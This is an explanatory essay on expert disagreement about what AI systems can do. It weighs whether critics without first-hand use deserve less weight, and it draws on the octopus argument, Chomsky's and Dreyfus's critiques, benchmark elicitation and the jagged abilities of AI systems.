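# Expert disagreement about AI capabilities and the value of first-hand use

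## The dispute over critics who have not used AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and computer code came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and well-informed people have disagreed ever since about what these systems can do. Many heavy users think that critics who have never worked with a current system, or who tried a weak one long ago, have not much to contribute on the question. Little writes in *Effective AI Assessment Requires Real Experience* that the loudest critics "don't actually use AI systems in meaningful ways". Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, makes the same criticism of him, and its subtitle asks him to "please download Claude Code",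 a programming tool from Anthropic.

Critics usually answer in one of two ways. Some reply that using AI systems can mislead the user. Bjarnason, in *Trusting your own judgement on 'AI' is a huge risk*, likens trying out a chatbot to testing homeopathy on one's own cold. Others reply that their criticism never depended on use. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, told a Seattle audience in 2023, "I don't use it, and I won't use it", according to GeekWire.

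Some critics oppose AI without being ignorant of it. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), which takes up a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about a growing gap in understanding, describes three camps: power users, doubters who do not use the systems' full capabilities, and resisters who understand the technology and want no part of it. The charge of ignorance fits the doubters, but people often make it against the resisters too, partly because critics of both kinds tend to say that AI "does not work". The writer Danilo Campos, whom the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) quoted, warned that calling AI useless destroys a critic's credibility with everyone whose own experience contradicts it.

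### What people use when they use AI

Developers first train a language model on a large part of the internet to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The Argument's columnist installed GPT-2, a model with only this first stage of training, on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire instead of answering, because in ordinary text more text of the same sort usually follows such a phrase. Companies therefore train their models further. Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what a request asks, and reinforcement learning rewards the responses the company prefers, such as accurate ones.

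As a reader objected beneath the column, a finished model still produces text by predicting tokens, and the later training only changes which tokens it predicts. The columnist therefore overstates the case in concluding that it is false to describe ChatGPT as guessing the next word. The columnist argues more convincingly that readers can learn almost nothing from this description about which tasks the finished model can do.

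Most people use AI models through a product such as ChatGPT, and one product can run on several models of very different strength. Companies commonly offer a free tier, often with a weaker model or less computing time, and keep their frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time, for people who pay. Users can easily miss the differences even within a product. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the product. When asked how recent its knowledge was, it answered April 2024. People can truthfully say they use ChatGPT whether they chat with its voice mode or pay for its strongest model.

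In a passage that Willison reproduced in December 2023, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described asking audiences which models they had used. Nearly everyone raised a hand for free ChatGPT, but almost no one did for GPT-4, then the stronger model. Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening" later made a similar point, likening judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone. Business AI's *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reported that the essay had 65 million views after two days, and noted that Shumer runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Briefly's *In defense of not paying for AI* quotes the flip-phone line and disagrees with it, arguing that people can learn a lot about the state of AI without a subscription.

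An agent is a model set up to carry out many steps by itself, and the harness is the software around the model that gives it the tools and memory to do this. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, and in April 2026 The Decoder gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Thinking as examples of models that ran inside them. The programmer Thomas Ptacek described how a coding agent works in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* in June 2025. The agent searches a project's files, writes new code into them, compiles it and runs the tests. If the model calls a function that does not exist, the compiler reports an error, the harness feeds the error back, and the model tries again. Someone who pastes code from a chat window into an editor gets only the broken first attempt. The harness contains no AI, and Ptacek reckons that a programmer could write a good one in a weekend.

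Two more terms concern evidence that does not come from personal use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A randomized controlled trial is an experiment in which chance decides who or what gets the treatment. For instance, to learn whether an AI tool speeds up programmers, researchers might draw lots to decide which tasks the programmers may use it for. This keeps the programmers from saving the tool for easy tasks, which would skew the comparison.

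### What "AI works" can mean

*Let's talk about LLMs* (large language models), a programmer's essay from April 2026, avoids the word "AI" because it is so vague that people get bogged down in its different meanings. The word "works" is worse because it can express at least seven different claims, and a person can consistently accept some of them and reject the rest.

Capability is what a system can do under some achievable conditions, so one success is enough to show it, however many attempts failed before. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites the proof as evidence of how far AI systems have come.

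Reliability is how often a system succeeds. Williams also cites a measure from the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that frontier models complete half the time. Length here means how long the tasks take skilled people. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This growth in capability is striking, but the models still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

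A system is useful if it helps someone do what they want to do, after accounting for its price and the work of checking its output. Usefulness therefore depends on more than reliability. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu writes that an agent will do things that would get a human fired on the spot, and that he responds by starting many more agents. Cheap attempts can be worthwhile even when many are bad, as long as the user can tell which ones are bad.

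AI has economic value if a firm or an economy gains more from it than it spends. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, has cited a 2025 MIT study in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilots saw little or no return. Understanding AI found that the 95% applied to custom-built enterprise tools. Pilots with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude led to successful implementation 40% of the time, and the same business users who distrusted the custom tools praised the ordinary chatbots. The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence that the models are useless, although a 40% success rate does not prove there is a boom.

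Claims about understanding concern whether AI systems in any real sense comprehend what they produce. Harper denies that they do in the sentence from The Atlantic, but much depends on how understanding is defined. Claims about future progress, such as the forecast that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, are a separate kind. Williams defends what he calls responsible skepticism, which means accepting that present systems are highly capable and improving fast while doubting that the change will be as quick or as large as the boldest forecasters expect.

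The last question is whether the technology is good. Dave had AI write nearly all of several medium-sized software projects and studied the results, but the worries he describes in *Some thoughts on LLM coding* are non-technical. White finds ChatGPT useful for recalling a word on the tip of her tongue, but she also wants critics to hold AI companies to account for abusive labor practices and false promises.

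Much of the dispute comes from people shifting between these claims. In late 2024 the journalist Casey Newton described a camp of skeptics who think that "AI is fake and it sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied by going through the skeptics group by group. Cognitive scientists doubted that language models could reason and form abstractions as people do; linguists doubted that fluent models understand language; others feared for art or for schools. Riley said that none of these groups thought AI was fake or that it sucked. He observed that nobody would need to worry about students using AI to avoid thinking if it were fake.

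Some critics do mix the claims, however. The Philosophical Salon (2026) accuses Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna of doing so in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. They write that AI "does not work" for most people on earth, yet they document at length how translators, illustrators and editors have lost work to it. The essay calls these positions incompatible, since nobody would want output that was truly garbage. But people do buy products that fail. Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* gives the example of ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system on which police departments spent millions although its error rate was always too high. Workers can likewise lose their jobs to an unreliable tool because managers believe in it. Bender and Hanna's positions are therefore compatible if "does not work" means "is not reliable enough for the job", but not if it means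 that the output is worthless to everyone who uses it.

### How much use counts

"Has not used AI" is nearly as loose a phrase as "AI works". It can describe people in quite different positions:

- Some have made no use of the systems at all, as Bender said of herself and chatbots in 2023.
- Some know them by proxy. They have read transcripts, watched clips of a chatbot failing, or had someone else run a test for them.
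- Some tried an old or free version once. Ptacek was addressing them when he wrote that anyone who had tried and failed to code with a language model six months earlier was not doing what serious users now do.
- Some use AI regularly, but in another field. Ptacek puts himself here for everything except software: he is "inclined to believe the skeptics" about art, music and writing.
- Some have used a frontier model on their own work over a long period. Avdi, in *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, reports a year of it, with tests, reviews and automatic quality checks at every stage, and says that it yielded some of the best code he has delivered at scale.

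These positions are hard to rank. Years with a weak model may teach a person less about current AI than two weeks with a strong one. Real cases are also hard to classify. One reader who disputed The Argument's column had used Anthropic's model on a real programming project of their own and judged it at best no better than doing the work by hand. This was first-hand use, but through a harness called aider rather than the tool that the column told Harper to download.

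### The argument for discounting

Set out in steps, the heavy users' argument runs as follows.

1. What an AI system can do is an empirical question.
2. First-hand use is the best way, or the only way, to learn the answer.
3. This critic lacks such use.
4. So this critic's assessment deserves little weight.

The opening premise applies only to claims that observation can settle. Claims about capability, reliability and usefulness qualify once the model, harness and number of attempts are specified. Claims about economic value also qualify, though no single user can observe it. Observation cannot settle whether AI is good, at least as a whole, and it can settle whether AI understands only after the parties agree on what would count as understanding. The premise also rules out settling a claim from the mechanism alone. The fact that a system "only predicts the next word" may be a fair reason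 to predict that it cannot do something, but if the system then does it, the prediction was wrong.

The premise about first-hand use has a strong and a weak version. If use is the only way to learn what a system can do, then benchmark scores, experiments and other people's reports must provide almost no evidence, including the reports that enthusiasts publish to persuade others. If use is merely the best way, then a person's own trials must tell them more than the other evidence available to them, the tasks they happen to try must be a fair guide to the tasks in dispute, and they must read the results correctly. Goedecke is agnostic on the last condition, saying that people may be able to sense how good a model is from the feel of working with it, but that it would be "very easy to fool yourself".

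Anyone who claims that a particular critic lacks first-hand experience needs evidence. Bender said in 2023 that she lacked it. The Argument's columnist tells Harper to download Claude Code but does not report what Harper had already tried, so readers must infer his inexperience from his opinions. If skepticism alone counted as proof of inexperience, no critic could ever qualify as experienced. The accuser must also specify how much relevant use the question requires. A novelist who works with a frontier model every day may still lack the relevant experience for a dispute about programming.

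Even if all this is granted, the conclusion also requires an assumption that usually goes unstated, that the critic has no other good source of evidence. Someone who has never opened a chatbot but has read the trials and questioned the people who ran them has better evidence than someone who has seen three funny videos. Giving a critic's assessment little weight also leaves the question roughly where it stood before the critic spoke, and gives no reason to believe the opposite. The four steps don't depend on whether the person is skeptical, so if they hold, they apply equally to an investor or a minister who praises AI without having used it.

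## Criticisms that do not depend on having used the system

The argument for discounting inexperienced critics applies only to their claims about what AI systems can do. A critic can find out how much electricity a data center uses, for example, without ever using a chatbot. In practice, though, most critics soon discuss capabilities too.

### Harms and costs

Bender covers most of the usual complaints in *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, a Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter post about people she met at a science-fiction convention. She objects that companies built image generators on stolen art, that data workers endure terrible conditions to keep horrific output away from users, and that the systems use a lot of energy. She cites an estimate by Luccioni and colleagues that composing an answer takes 30 times as much energy as extracting similar text from a source. She also thinks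 that people who have ChatGPT polish their work emails never learn to write them and end up sounding like everyone else.

Using the products adds little to the complaints about art, labor and energy. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, Weil (2023) reported that OpenAI's contract workers included people in Kenya who earned $2 an hour reading and tagging the worst material on the internet. Using ChatGPT every day for a year would not have revealed this, or that a handful of companies control the industry and employ or finance many of the academics who understand the models.

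The conclusions that critics draw from such facts, however, depend on how well the system works. Whether using thirty times the energy is wasteful depends on how useful the composed answer is. If it saves someone an hour, the extra energy may be trivial, but if it is wrong, any energy used is too much. The worry about lost skills assumes that ChatGPT writes emails well enough for people to stop practicing. The complaint about bland prose is about output that a different prompt or a later model could change.

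One of Bender's arguments holds even if the system's output is superb. Someone who ran a role-playing game had been generating pictures of the characters, and her points about theft, labor and energy did not persuade them. They were persuaded when she said that every use builds the case for training the next model and building the next data center.

Bender's lecture slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024), contain both sorts of argument. She holds that a chatbot would be a bad replacement for a search engine even if it were right 100% of the time, because people who receive a finished answer no longer refine their question or compare sources. Better models could not refute this, although a study of how people search might. But she also says that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance", and that checking it properly takes longer than finding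 the answer some other way. Those are claims about reliability and usefulness, which need to be measured. "By chance" is also an odd description of a system that is right 95% of the time, a case she herself raises as arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time. She probably means that nothing in the model's mechanism is directed at truth, but that does not settle how often its output is wrong.

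### Refusal on principle

In her newsletter post, Bender argues for making "no" a workable answer to chatbots, without calling for a ban. She compares them to the face scans at US airports, which travelers may decline. She declines every time, to keep up the habit and to make refusing easier for other people. She also compares AI to plastic, which is in everything, so living without it now takes a great deal of time and money. AI is not yet so deeply embedded, so refusing it can still make a difference.

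Opposition to data centers is a coherent reason to avoid chatbots, even for testing, and it does not depend on how good they are. A vegetarian can likewise object to eating steak without tasting it. A fellow panelist at the convention replied that people shouldn't be eating beef or flying to conventions either, but this shows at most that opponents of data centers are inconsistent.

A better reply is that critics who refuse to use the systems lose a source of evidence. They should either get evidence about the systems' capabilities elsewhere or make no claims about them. Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the professions, makes a version of this complaint in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. He calls it "irrational rejectionism" when critics dismiss a system's usefulness or potential without bothering to see it in action. The charge has some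 force against Bender's remarks about chance and checking time, unless she has good evidence from other people's tests, but it doesn't apply to her remarks about stolen art.

A few dozen test prompts would also add almost nothing to the demand for data centers, while a critic who gets capabilities wrong loses the readers who know better, as Campos warned in the passage Willison quoted. Bender could answer that making exceptions weakens a habit. That seems reasonable for a campaigner but less convincing from someone who wants to be believed about what chatbots can do.

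### Newton's two camps

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two groups after a conference in Berkeley left him struck by how far apart they were. External critics write about AI on social networks and in newsletters, while internal critics build or study it. He associated the external critics with the view that AI "is fake and sucks" and the internal critics with the view that it is real and dangerous, which he shared. As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend the following year, and a list of applications, including a bank's report that it had halved its customers' losses to scams. He wrote that the external critics were focused on AI's weakest abilities while practitioners were improving its strongest ones.

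The skeptics strongly disliked this. Riley found hardly anyone in his survey who thought AI was fake, but he made a partial exception for a group of commentators that included the journalist Ed Zitron. When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only members of that group. Willison (2024), a heavy user of language models, accepted Riley's label of "technical AI skeptic", so skeptics and users overlap.

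In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objected that Newton assumed a stupid AI can't be dangerous. He argued that a system with no grasp of facts works well enough for propaganda, and that the military might choose targets with a system that makes things up. Karpf likewise wrote that skeptics like him consider generative AI very dangerous because it does not work as advertised. He distinguished technology that works as intended and causes trouble at scale from technology that institutions build into critical systems while it is still flawed. Newton's phrase "real and dangerous" covers only the first kind.

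Karpf and Marcus are right that the division leaves out their position, which is that AI is harmful because it fails. But this position is more open to challenge than the complaints about energy or copyright, because it depends on evidence of failure that goes out of date. Both men also relied on reports that progress was slowing, and Karpf concluded that Marcus had been right. Yet by METR's measure, progress has been faster since 2024 than before.

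More use of ChatGPT would probably not have corrected this mistake, although Marcus says in his first reply that he almost never feels the need to use language models. His second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had seen data that neither Marcus nor Newton had.

### The octopus argument

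Some critics infer what a system can never do from how developers build it. Bender told TIME that expecting a machine-learning system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic". Bender and Koller (2020) make the argument at greater length in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding).

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and each pair (e, i) in M joins an expression to an intent it can evoke. To understand e is to recover i. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contains expressions but not intents. They conclude that such a system cannot learn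 meaning, however much text it gets.

The octopus thought experiment illustrates this. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

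Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make a claim about understanding, that the octopus does not know what the words refer to, and a claim about behavior, that its replies will eventually reveal this. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2, which people who cite the octopus as pure armchair reasoning tend to forget. In December 2019 they typed A's plea for help into a GPT-2 demonstration, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more elaborate prompt, in which a survivalist starts to give advice, and printed the first five completions without picking the worst. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They made some effort at elicitation, varying the characters in the prompt and noting which pair gave the best results.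 In another test, they had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM" (language model).

The prediction about arithmetic had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described that May, was also trained only to predict text, and it got every two-digit addition in the company's test right when the prompt included worked examples. Three years later, in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Marcus conceded that Google's Minerva model seemed to manage two-digit arithmetic. But it failed completely at multiplying four-digit numbers, and he inferred that it was matching stored examples. That was a fair inference about Minerva, but a much weaker claim than the one about three plus five. Current chatbots also give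 A sensible advice about the bear.

One of two replies open to defenders is to treat the scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic", in the words of *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. On that reading, the argument about understanding still stands, but it no longer implies that any system will fail at any task.

The other defense of the argument is that today's chatbots are not language models in Bender and Koller's sense. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning if it also trained on photographs linked to text, or on code with unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Modern chatbots go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and many of them train on images, so their successes don't refute the original argument. But then the argument doesn't show what these chatbots can't do either, and a critic who relies on this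 defense can't also use the octopus thought experiment against ChatGPT.

Whether any of these systems understands depends partly on how one defines meaning, and trying a chatbot will not settle that disagreement. Weil reports that Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, defines a word's meaning by the contexts in which it appears, without requiring a link to things in the world. On that definition, the octopus had learned a good deal of meaning from the cable alone. Bender and Koller reply that "use" means people using language in the world to communicate with each other, which is more than the distribution of words in text.

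Trials can settle a related claim, that models only reproduce surface patterns such as which words tend to occur near each other. Many people now read this strong claim into "stochastic parrot", a phrase Bender and her co-authors coined in 2021 for a system that stitches linguistic forms together without reference to meaning. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested the claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). They gave models plain-English rules for invented languages, with no sample output, and chose rules for which familiar word patterns would often lead to a wrong answer. They ran four models, one of them in two modes, 50 times on each rule. At least one model clearly followed every rule, most models followed most of them, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

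One of the models, a version of Llama without instruction tuning, showed weaker effects. Zimmerman and colleagues say they have shown some abstraction under some conditions, but not humanlike understanding. That is enough to refute the strong parrot claim. It doesn't affect Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, since a model can follow the written rules of an invented language without ever having encountered the things that words refer to.

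### Chomsky's essay

The linguist Noam Chomsky is best known for the theory that humans are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages a child can learn. *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (March 2023), argues that programs like ChatGPT differ so profoundly from human minds that they have "ineradicable defects". The essay gives several examples, only one of which the authors report trying.

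*The False Promise of ChatGPT* says that a program "may well" take the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. "John ate" means that John ate something, so a program might fill in the missing object here in the same way. The essay does not report trying the sentence on ChatGPT, which would have taken a minute. Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, did try it, and reported in *The False Promise of Chomskyism* that ChatGPT handled it. However, he describes testing whether ChatGPT could tell from context if the words were a complete sentence or a fragment, which is not the confusion that the essay predicted. Marcus, who defended the essay, conceded that it was careless with anecdotes, but pointed out that one reply from a system as erratic as ChatGPT proves little either way.

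Later models still have trouble with some English syntax. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), GPT-5 scored from 0.27 to 1.00 on different sets of sentences and did worse than the older GPT-4o on several of them. The researchers chose structures that are also hard for people, so the low scores don't justify the essay's phrase "linguistic incompetence", but they suggest that the general worry had some basis.

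In another example, a person who drops an apple can describe what happens, predict it, or explain it by saying that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. The authors hold that machine learning only describes and predicts. They do not report asking ChatGPT for an explanation, and current models readily produce ones like this. Chomsky could respond that producing the words of an explanation is not explaining. If so, the example is about understanding and gives no reason to expect bad answers.

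They did run one trial, in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars (make it habitable for humans) and pressed it for its own view. ChatGPT declined to give one, and the authors diagnosed a "moral indifference born of unintelligence". Aaronson objected that OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to be reticent because it is a consumer product. The authors had said nearly the same thing a few paragraphs earlier, where they described programmers restricting ChatGPT to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls had led into posting racist messages in 2016. First-hand use did not help them here, because they mistook a company's policy for a limit of the technology.

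Their most durable claim is that these programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Linguists think that the rules of human languages work on phrases nested inside other phrases. An impossible language might instead have a rule based on counting words, such as putting a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. Researchers test the claim by training models on real languages and altered versions of them, then comparing how easily the models learn each. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) explains that the altered languages replace the tree structure of a sentence with fixed positions in a sequence of words.

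A 2024 result that seemed to refute Chomsky has not held up well. Julie Kallini and colleagues reported that models had more difficulty learning impossible languages than English. A 2025 review, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, concluded that models often learn real languages and many impossible ones equally well, and that the impossible languages they have difficulty learning are simply more complex or random. The hardest language in the 2024 study consisted of randomly shuffled words. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to more languages, measuring how well a model learned to predict each one during training. The models learned the altered versions as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

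Researchers still disagree about how to set up the comparison. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) criticizes the 2024 study's ranking of impossible languages as arbitrary. On present evidence, though, Chomsky was closer to the truth than his critics allowed, and using ChatGPT would not have helped anyone discover this.

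The claim supports a conclusion about people. If a model learns impossible languages as easily as real ones, it is a poor theory of how children learn to speak. Chomsky emailed Marcus that the flaw was a matter of principle and "irremediable", and that any improvement in performance would only reveal it more clearly. But if no performance could count against the claim, the claim can't predict performance. The essay nevertheless goes on to say that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious", which doesn't follow.

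### Dreyfus and the chess program

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had tried something similar in 1965. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a paper for the research institute RAND, he compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early successes were no sign that they would ever make gold. Most of the programs he discussed were what people now call symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that human thinking doesn't work like this. A chess master sees which part of the board matters before counting out any moves, and a listener ignores irrelevant meanings of a word without first listing them. He thought a program that had to check the alternatives one at a time would have too many to get through.

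Dreyfus's best example of the field's overconfidence was chess. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1965 Dreyfus, working from published results, pointed out that no program played even decent amateur chess and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and AI researchers were delighted. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that a computer could not play chess.

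Dreyfus was right about what he had written, but his theory gave readers reason to expect that a program without a master's intuition would remain a poor player. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while searching about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but a machine didn't have to play the same way to win.

Dreyfus was much more accurate about symbolic AI as a whole than the people who laughed at him. Simon's forecast was off by thirty years. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense as rules, and ran into the trouble with context and relevance that Dreyfus had described. The chatbots that eventually learned to hold a conversation picked up their background knowledge from text, without anyone having to write it down as rules. Dreyfus had reached his diagnosis by reading the researchers'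 papers and thinking about how people act, and his losing a game of chess was no evidence against it. But he was diagnosing one method, and critics can't assume the diagnosis applies to neural networks just because they are also called AI. His remark about the standard of computer chess was accurate when he made it but out of date within two years.

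## What a trial of an AI system shows, and for how long

A report of someone's trial of a chatbot can go out of date as quickly as Dreyfus's remark about chess programs. The report may be true, but what it shows about AI depends on whether the system succeeded or failed, how the person ran the trial, and how long ago they ran it.

### Why one success outweighs one failure

An AI system has a capability if it can do the task under some achievable conditions, so one success is enough to show the capability, provided that someone has checked the result and that memorization, luck or the user's hints don't explain it. One failure shows much less, because the system might have succeeded under other conditions.

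A trial that Aaronson (2025), in *The QMA Singularity*, describes could easily have gone down as a failure. He and Freek Witteveen were proving a theorem about quantum computing. They had a matrix that changed with a parameter θ, and they needed to show that its largest eigenvalue (roughly, a number that measures how much the matrix stretches things) could not start near 0 and then spend a long time extremely close to 1. Aaronson gave the problem to GPT-5 Thinking. After five minutes it returned a confident answer that he could tell was wrong. He explained how he knew, and it tried again. After a few such rounds, within half an hour, it suggested looking at the function

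Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ)),

where E(θ) is the matrix and the λᵢ(θ) are its eigenvalues. When an eigenvalue comes close to 1, its fraction in the sum becomes enormous, so the function tracks what the two men cared about. It is also a ratio of polynomials of limited degree, which makes it manageable. They checked without AI that the idea worked, and it became a key step in their proof.

Some readers suspected that GPT-5 got the function from its training data. Sasho Nikolov commented that other researchers had already used the same function to control how close a matrix's largest eigenvalue gets to 1. Sam Hopkins thought it extremely likely that variants appear often in the training data, though he found it extraordinary that the model could pick the right idea for the problem. If they are right, the trial is poor evidence that GPT-5 invents techniques, but it is still good evidence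 that GPT-5 can find a known technique that two experts had not thought of and fit it to their problem.

Aaronson also helped by rejecting GPT-5's wrong answers and explaining what was wrong with them, though he never suggested the function. The trial therefore shows what GPT-5 could do with an expert correcting it, which may be more than it could do alone. Luck is the least likely explanation, because a formula that makes a proof work is much harder to guess than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

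If Aaronson had given up after five minutes, he could have truthfully reported that the system failed. Users often give up at that point, but the failure may have little to do with what the system can do. They may have worded the request badly or left out something the system needed. The system may have lacked a tool, such as the ability to run code. The product may have been running a weak model, as Willison found with ChatGPT's voice mode.

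Sometimes an AI system is marked wrong because of an error in the test. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which, Tier 4, are at research level. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the group discovered in January 2026 that its grader had mishandled one problem, and gave GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 credit for answers they had already submitted. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Professional mathematicians wrote these problems, so someone who types a question into a chatbot in a hurry should expect to make mistakes too.

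### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a system to show what it can do, through instructions, tools, time and repeated attempts, and it can change a result enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 scores for one model in two harnesses. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations to make room. At the same high level of reasoning effort, the model scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. At medium effort, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%.

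Anyone who had seen only the 38.6% could reasonably have concluded that GPT-6 Astra fails at most such games. It did in that harness, but it could solve nearly all of them once it no longer had to start its thinking afresh. At high effort, the run with the better harness cost about $19,000, against $41,000 for the other, so the better score did not come from spending more money.

Psychologists have met this problem before, with subjects who can't explain why they failed. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction that Chomsky introduced into linguistics to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has slipped. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in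 experiments they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported things to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Firestone found similar cases among image-recognition systems. Researchers had made patterns of visual noise that such systems confidently labeled "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The systems had to choose a label from a fixed list, so they could not answer "black and white stripes". Their answers looked like proof that they did not see anything the way people do, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

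A defender of AI could use this distinction to excuse every failure. Firestone guards against that by citing cases in which a fairer test confirmed that the ability was missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. In another study, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge how two shapes relate. The networks easily learned to tell whether the shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they did little better than chance at telling whether the two were the same.

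The networks passed other tasks that required them to process the drawings and choose between two answers, so neither requirement explains their trouble with "same". A person testing a chatbot can use this method. If the chatbot can't summarize an uploaded contract, the tester can ask it to copy out the second paragraph. If it can't do that either, the file probably never reached the model, and the trial doesn't show how well the model understands contracts.

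Firestone's question about competence, however, concerns what is inside the system, whereas a claim about capability concerns only what the system can be made to do. If a harness supplies the memory that a model lacks, the model with its harness can do the task. A critic who replies that the harness deserves the credit is now talking about the model on its own. That may be worth discussing, but an employer deciding whether to buy the product doesn't need to settle it.

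### Jaggedness

An easy question is a poor test of an AI system because AI abilities are jagged, meaning that a system does some hard tasks well and fails some easy ones. Firestone mentioned machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail on 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. People expect abilities to come in a certain order. Someone who can't add is very unlikely to be able to prove theorems, so an easy question is a quick test of a person.

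AI performance is jagged even among tasks that look equally hard to an outsider. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-written papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The paper also reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company had nothing to publish on roughly nine out of ten. A mathematician who tried the model on one of those 4,000 problems that week would most likely have seen it fail, even though OpenAI was announcing one of the largest collections of new results in the history of mathematics.

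Which model scores highest can depend on the field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Astra had the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 outscored it by 167 to 164. Within programming, the choice of language matters too. In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, Ptacek was delighted with the code that models wrote for him in Go, but he sympathized with programmers who couldn't get good results in Rust and said that he and they were not having the same argument.

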